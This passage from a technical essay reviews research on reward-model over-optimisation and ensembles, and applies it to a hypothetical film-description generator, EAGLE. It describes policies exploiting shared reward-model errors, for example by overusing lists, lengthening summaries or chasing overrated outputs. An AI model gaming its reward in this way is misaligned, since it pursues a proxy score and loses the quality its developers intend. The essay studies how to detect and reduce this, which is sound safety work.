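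Once Li and colleagues put the two scores on the same scale, multiplying them was only slightly better than adding them. This suggests that the poor results for addition in *Forty Shades of Blue* came partly from the choice of weights. *Forty Shades of Blue* also tested Darling, with less favourable results. Average accuracy on the seven general tests fell from 62.9% to 57.9% with one set of training prompts and stayed almost unchanged with another. A rival's implementation may not show Darling at its best, but the results suggest that the method is sensitive to its training data.

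EAGLE could not use Darling's formula unchanged, because almost any description differs in meaning from nearly all the films in MovieLens and would get a diversity score close to 1. A more useful version would compare the new description only with the most similar existing ones. If it used three, the novelty score could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

This would give up a kind of novelty that matters to EAGLE, a difference in audience rather than plot. A judge of meaning might treat a new musical as a copy of an existing drama with the same story, even if the musical would appeal to people who had never enjoyed that kind of drama. It might also reward a crime story for moving from Chicago to Lisbon when the same people would watch it. Training the classifier on differences between audiences would fit EAGLE's purpose better, but the labels would have to come from ratings of existing films, so the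 classifier could be wrong about unfamiliar films too.

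## Ensembles, uncertainty penalties and retraining the encoder

Penalties and caps can limit the damage from encoder errors, but they don't make the encoder more accurate. Developers can try to improve the score by training several encoders and combining their results, or by retraining the encoder as the policy starts to produce new kinds of description.

### Combining several scores

If encoders make different mistakes, a description that one of them overrates will usually get a lower score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine such scores. If k encoders give a description the utilities U₁ to Uₖ, with mean Ū, the combined score can be:

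- the mean, Ū;
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the k utilities;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, Ū − w × (1/k) Σ (Uᵢ − Ū)², where the constant w sets the price of disagreement.

Suppose three encoders score four candidate films as follows, with w = 1. The figures are invented.

| Film | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 | Encoder 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
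| A, sound | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| B, overrated by two encoders | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| C, overrated by all three | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| D, a genuine content gap | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Without film C, all three rules select A. This is better than using encoder 1 or encoder 2 alone, either of which would select B. But the rules do not select D, the genuine content gap, which encoder 3 alone would select. When C is among the candidates, all three rules select it. The variance penalty has almost no effect on C because its three scores are nearly identical.

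For D to beat A, encoder 2 would have had to score D slightly above 0.62 under the mean, but above 0.78 under the minimum. Cautious rules therefore require the encoders to nearly agree, which is hardest to achieve for films unlike those in the training data. Some of those films are errors like B, and others are the content gaps that the search is meant to find.

Taking the median would be worse here. Without C, it would choose B, because two of the three encoders overrate that film. The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the utilities. If every utility were ten times as large, the variance would be a hundred times as large, so w would have to be divided by ten to have the same effect. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem.

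### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues tested these rules on reward models for chatbots, using a design similar to that of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. Each ensemble contained five smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. All five started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

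With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising their variance showed no over-optimisation. Taking the mean avoided it with accurate labels but not with noisy ones. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single reward model's with accurate labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation in policies trained with PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty to either rule prevented it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a penalty 20 times as strong, which significantly lowered the gold score.

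The spread of scores within the ensemble helps to explain why the cautious rules worked. With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained reward models on human annotations instead of a gold model's choices and also varied the pretraining. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models per size for each task.

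These reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. On a Reddit summarisation task, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Good accuracy on familiar data therefore doesn't determine which outputs a search will favour.

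Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and used the mean score to select summaries. They then used a larger reward model to compare the selected summaries with those of the starting policy.

| Source of the score | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

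Varying the pretraining seed across ensemble members helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed. The combination rule mattered less, and the mean usually matched or nearly matched the best rule. In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell as optimisation went further. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. Scores from a separate language model not trained on the same preference data showed more over-optimisation than the larger reward model's scores did.

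The members of even the most varied ensembles shared errors. In the human data for a helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After training on the ensemble's mean score, the policy used lists in about half of its answers. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Each of these changes raised the score from every member of the ensemble, so combining the scores did not prevent them.

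Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong way when outputs are far from the training data. In the earlier example of plot twists, this could happen if several encoders fit straight lines to the ratings of thrillers with zero to two twists, all starting at 3.0 stars and rising by 0.38 to 0.42 stars per twist. For a thriller with twelve twists, their predictions would range from about 7.6 to 8.0 stars. The predictions would differ by only about half a star, but all would be at least 2.5 stars too high.

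### What correlated errors leave behind

Afrin and Shihab analyse how much an ensemble can gain when its members' errors are correlated. Suppose each of k scores has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum contains k terms equal to σ² and k(k − 1) terms equal to ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

σ² × [1/k + (k − 1)ρ/k].

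As k grows, this approaches ρσ² and never falls below it when ρ is positive. The expected variance among the scores themselves, which is what the penalty measures, is σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k, provided that the scores share the same offset. With σ² = 1, the figures are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Error variance of the mean, 5 scores | Error variance of the mean, 20 scores | Variance among 5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
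| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

For five scores, the error variance of the mean and the variance among the scores always add up to σ². So if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose scores differ less has the less accurate mean. The scores may agree closely because their errors are small or because all the encoders share large errors.

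Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't separate these two explanations. Film C's scores average 0.97, and its true value might be 0.97, with tiny errors in the scores, or 0.50, with an error of about 0.47 in each. Both cases produce the same three scores, so no rule for combining them can distinguish the two cases, and developers need evidence from outside the ensemble.

The formula also gives an effective ensemble size, k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], which is the number of uncorrelated scores that would be equally useful. Afrin and Shihab tested reward models from several families and found that four had an effective size of about 1.5. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would have an effective size of only 1.8. The true sizes may be somewhat larger, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes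 look like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

An ensemble's advantage also has to withstand a larger search. For errors with light tails, Afrin and Shihab show that the average amount by which the winning score overstates true value, apart from any constant offset, is at most

√(2v log K)

where K is the number of candidates and v bounds the spread of the average error. For normal errors, v is its variance. With five scores and a correlation of 0.5, v is 60% of its value for a single score. The limit for a search of about 2,150 candidates is then the same as the limit for a search of 100 with one score. So an ensemble allows a longer search at the same risk, but the risk still grows with the search.

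A small experiment on school mathematics problems is consistent with this. For each problem, five reward models scored 32 answers written by a small language model. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer available. Using the minimum score or a disagreement penalty instead gave 10.8% in each case, which is not a reliable improvement. Using all five models rather than one raised the share of correct selections by about 3 percentage points on average and clearly reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the selected answers. The language model rarely solved these problems, so the comparison has little power to distinguish between the selection rules.

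### Building an ensemble of encoders

In EAGLE, how to combine encoders depends on whether they predict the same vectors. If several encoders learn from one set of behavioural embeddings, their outputs all estimate the same vector in the same coordinates. Developers can then average the vectors before computing the utility, or compute a utility from each vector and average the utilities.

Averaging the encoders' vectors gives the same predicted rating as averaging their separate predictions, because a dot product with the average vector equals the average of the dot products. But the two methods give different distances. Suppose a description copies an existing film at (3, 1), and two encoders return (3, 1.8) and (3, 0.2). Each vector is 0.8 from the film, so the average distance is 0.8. The average vector is (3, 1), so its distance from the film is 0, which is correct for a copy.

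Averaging vectors therefore reduces the false novelty from random encoder error, while averaging utilities does not. In the earlier calculation, an exact copy in 64 dimensions appeared about 0.8 away from the original. If four encoders made independent errors of that size, their average vector would be about 0.4 away. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 0.63 away.

If the encoders place a film in different groups, averaging can also create a false gap, as in the earlier example of the religious drama. Developers can guard against this by penalising the spread of the vectors. This penalty would also catch some disagreements that don't show up in the utilities, because vectors that are far apart can have the same predicted rating.

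Encoders trained on one set of embeddings also learn any errors in it. To vary those errors, developers can factorise the ratings several times and train an encoder on each result, but the coordinates will differ. For example, a second factorisation might rotate every vector by 90 degrees, moving the film at (3, 2) to (−2, 3) and the user at (1, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1). The predicted rating is still 4, but the average of the two film vectors is (0.5, 2.5), which gives the original user a predicted rating of 1.75. Unless developers first align the two spaces, they can compare the encoders only by utility, using the user and film vectors from each encoder's own factorisation.

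Utilities may not be on the same scale either. Predicted ratings are in stars in every factorisation, but distances can be systematically larger in one than in another. If this makes one encoder's utilities always 0.3 higher than another's, the minimum always comes from the lower one, and the ensemble gives the same result as that encoder alone. Eisenstein and colleagues faced a similar problem, because comparisons between two answers to a prompt don't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores for that prompt. They added a term to the training objective that pulled the scores towards zero. For EAGLE, developers could standardise each encoder's novelty term using its mean and standard deviation on the same held-out films.

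Starting each encoder from a different language model is probably the best way to vary the ensemble. Five copies of EAGLE's encoder that differ only in their fine-tuning seed would resemble the weaker ensembles in the 2023 experiments, and encoders built on models from different families should differ more. Developers could also have different language models write the training descriptions, since EAGLE's utility fell when GPT-4 did the rewriting.

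Training each factorisation on a separate part of the ratings would make their errors more independent but also larger. Coste and colleagues trained every ensemble member on all the data because smaller datasets made the members less accurate. In MovieLens, splitting the ratings would reduce accuracy most for obscure films, which already have few ratings.

The extra encoders would add little computation to EAGLE, because they would process only the final description in each round. The benefit is harder to predict. Combining image encoders in ReDiF improved FID by about one point at best, and the film encoders would all depend on the same MovieLens users, five-star scale and kind of written description. If any of these makes a film look better than it is, all the encoders' scores for that film will probably be too high.

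### Retraining on old labels

A fixed encoder has to be fairly accurate on every kind of film in its training data. Once the policy concentrates on one kind, developers could give up some accuracy on the others. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, do this by refitting the predictive model at every step of the search. Each old example x gets the weight

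p_search(x)/p_train(x)

where the two probabilities are those of producing x in the current search and in the training data. If a kind of film makes up 2% of the training data and 20% of what the search now produces, each example of it counts ten times.

Suppose the data include a few badly rated thrillers with five or six plot twists. A straight line fitted to all thrillers might still slope upwards, while a line fitted with most of the weight on those few would slope downwards and steer the search away from twelve twists. If the data stop at two twists, no weighting of the examples can reveal that ratings later fall.

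Unequal weights also leave less usable data. Fannjiang and Listgarten measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If ten films out of 1,000 have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 39. Raising each weight to the power of 0.2, as they did in their main experiment, increases it to about 980. But the ten films then count only 2.5 times as much as the others, instead of 100 times.

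That experiment searched for superconductors with a high critical temperature, the temperature below which they conduct electricity without resistance. A model fitted to data on 21,263 materials supplied the "true" values, and the oracle learned only from simulated examples based on the lower 80%. Fannjiang and Listgarten ran six search methods with and without autofocusing, ten times each.

Autofocusing raised the median true temperature of the most promising designs from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvin when used with conditioning by adaptive sampling, the method that stays close to the training data. The share of these designs that beat the best training example rose from 0.11% to 3.78%. The median and maximum improved for all six methods, but the oracle did not always become more accurate. With one method, the correlation between predicted and true temperatures fell from 0.92 to 0.65, even though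 the designs were better.

In a simpler example, autofocusing helped most when the training data contained some, but not too much, information about the best designs. It made little difference when the data were very poor or already good enough. The data may often be very poor when EAGLE searches for unusual films.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies the same idea to chatbots. People compare pairs of answers from the starting policy. The method later reweights those pairs by how likely the current policy is to produce them, relative to the starting policy. If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write each answer in a pair, the pair's weight is 2 × 2 = 4. The method then retrains the reward model with these weights, without new labels, and continues training the policy.

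On a summarisation task, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model compared the policy's summaries with reference summaries. Ordinary PPO won 62.9% of these comparisons, averaged over three seeds, and the new method won 73.6% after retraining the reward model twice. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

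Reweighting may not explain most of this gain, because the method also moves the reference policy for the KL penalty to the latest policy, as GARDO does. In a test with one seed, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. Also retraining the reward model once gave 68.6%, and retraining it twice gave 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep them stable, so a pair that became a million times more likely would count at most about 1.4% more than before. Some of the remaining gain may come from switching to a freshly trained reward model, whose errors differ from those the policy learned to exploit.

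Applying these weights to EAGLE would be difficult. The policy assigns probabilities to edit requests, but the encoder reads finished descriptions, and many sequences of edits could lead to the same description. Developers could instead train a classifier to distinguish the policy's descriptions from the training descriptions and calculate the weights from its output. But if the two sets are easy to tell apart, nearly all the training films will get weights close to zero, which would be a useful warning but would leave almost nothing to retrain on.

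*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors the policy computes while processing an answer. Small added layers combine these with the reward model's own representation of the text. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains the added layers and the final scoring layer to separate them more clearly. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, so the updates take little computation.

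With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 38.2%. On summarisation with a smaller model, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy at predicting human preferences on held-out data also rose, from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. The hidden states seem to matter, because updating only the final layer of an ordinary reward model raised the AlpacaEval win rate to just 31.8%. When random noise replaced the hidden states, the win rate fell to 26.4%.

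These results are encouraging, but R2M's training labels come from the reward model's own scores. If a policy produced films A and C from the earlier example, the update would treat C as the better film and push its score further above A's. Huang and colleagues show that this kind of training can improve a reward model that is already right most of the time, but not that it can correct an error that ranks the worse answer higher.

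### Labels for films that nobody has made

To correct a shared error, developers need new information about the kinds of film that the encoders get wrong. For a film that does not exist, they can ask people to rate the description, or they can have the film made and released. Ratings of descriptions are cheap, and developers can collect them while the policy is still training. But raters see only the text and may misjudge how much they would enjoy the film. Ratings of the finished film measure enjoyment directly but cost far more to obtain. They are also an imperfect label for the description, because they cover only one of the films that people could make from it.

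Suppose each description or film gets 100 ratings, enough to keep random differences between raters small. Also suppose that description ratings share an unknown bias, plus an error that varies between descriptions with a standard deviation of 0.6 stars, and that films made from the same description vary in quality with a standard deviation of 0.8 stars. A single film could then be a less accurate label for its description than the description ratings are. But the error from using single films averages to zero over many films, while the bias in description ratings remains however many people take part.

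The two kinds of label are more useful together. For each finished film, developers can subtract its rating from its description's rating. With the figures above, and ignoring the small differences between raters, the result has a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 star. Averaging it over four films would estimate the average bias with a standard error of 0.5 stars, and using 25 films would reduce the error to 0.2. Developers could then use this estimate to correct thousands of description ratings at once.

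The comparison with obscure real films, proposed earlier for measuring encoder error, can also give a first estimate of the bias without any production costs. But the bias may be different for very unusual films. People might enjoy reading about a musical with twelve plot twists and then find it exhausting to watch. Any production budget would therefore be best spent on unusual descriptions, where existing films are least useful for estimating the bias.

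Developers also have to decide which descriptions to test. If they choose those on which the encoders disagree, they will test B and D from the earlier table but miss C, which is the most dangerous film because all the encoders overrate it. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. A sensible test set would include some of the highest-scoring descriptions, some on which the encoders disagree, and some drawn at random from everything the policy proposes. The random ones could reveal good films that all the encoders underrate.

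The same tests could measure the error that the encoders share. Suppose developers have two outside measures of true value, such as description ratings and viewers' ratings. They subtract each measure from the ensemble's score and calculate the covariance between the two differences. If the measures' errors are independent of each other and of the encoders' errors, this covariance equals the variance of the ensemble's error. Afrin and Shihab confirmed the method in simulations, but it needs a great deal of data to guarantee anything. In their mathematics experiment, 80 pairs of answers were too few to give a useful upper limit, and they estimate that about 100,000 would be needed. Description ratings also probably don't fully meet the independence condition, since an appealing style could mislead both the raters and the encoders.

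New labels might barely change the encoder in an ordinary training run. If 25 new films were added to the 62,423 in MovieLens, they would make up only 0.04% of the data. Reweighting becomes more useful once the new labels exist, because the new films resemble what the policy is producing and would get large weights. Developers would need to hold some of the new labels out of training to check whether the encoder had improved on other unusual films or only memorised the ones it was trained on.

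The retrained encoder will also have errors that further optimisation can exploit, so developers will have to keep paying for new labels. For feature films, they could probably afford repeated rounds of description ratings and, at most, an occasional finished film. For short videos or simple products, they could make a small batch in every round. They should show each item to randomly chosen people rather than wait for volunteers, because the volunteers for an unusual video will mostly be people who already like that kind of thing.
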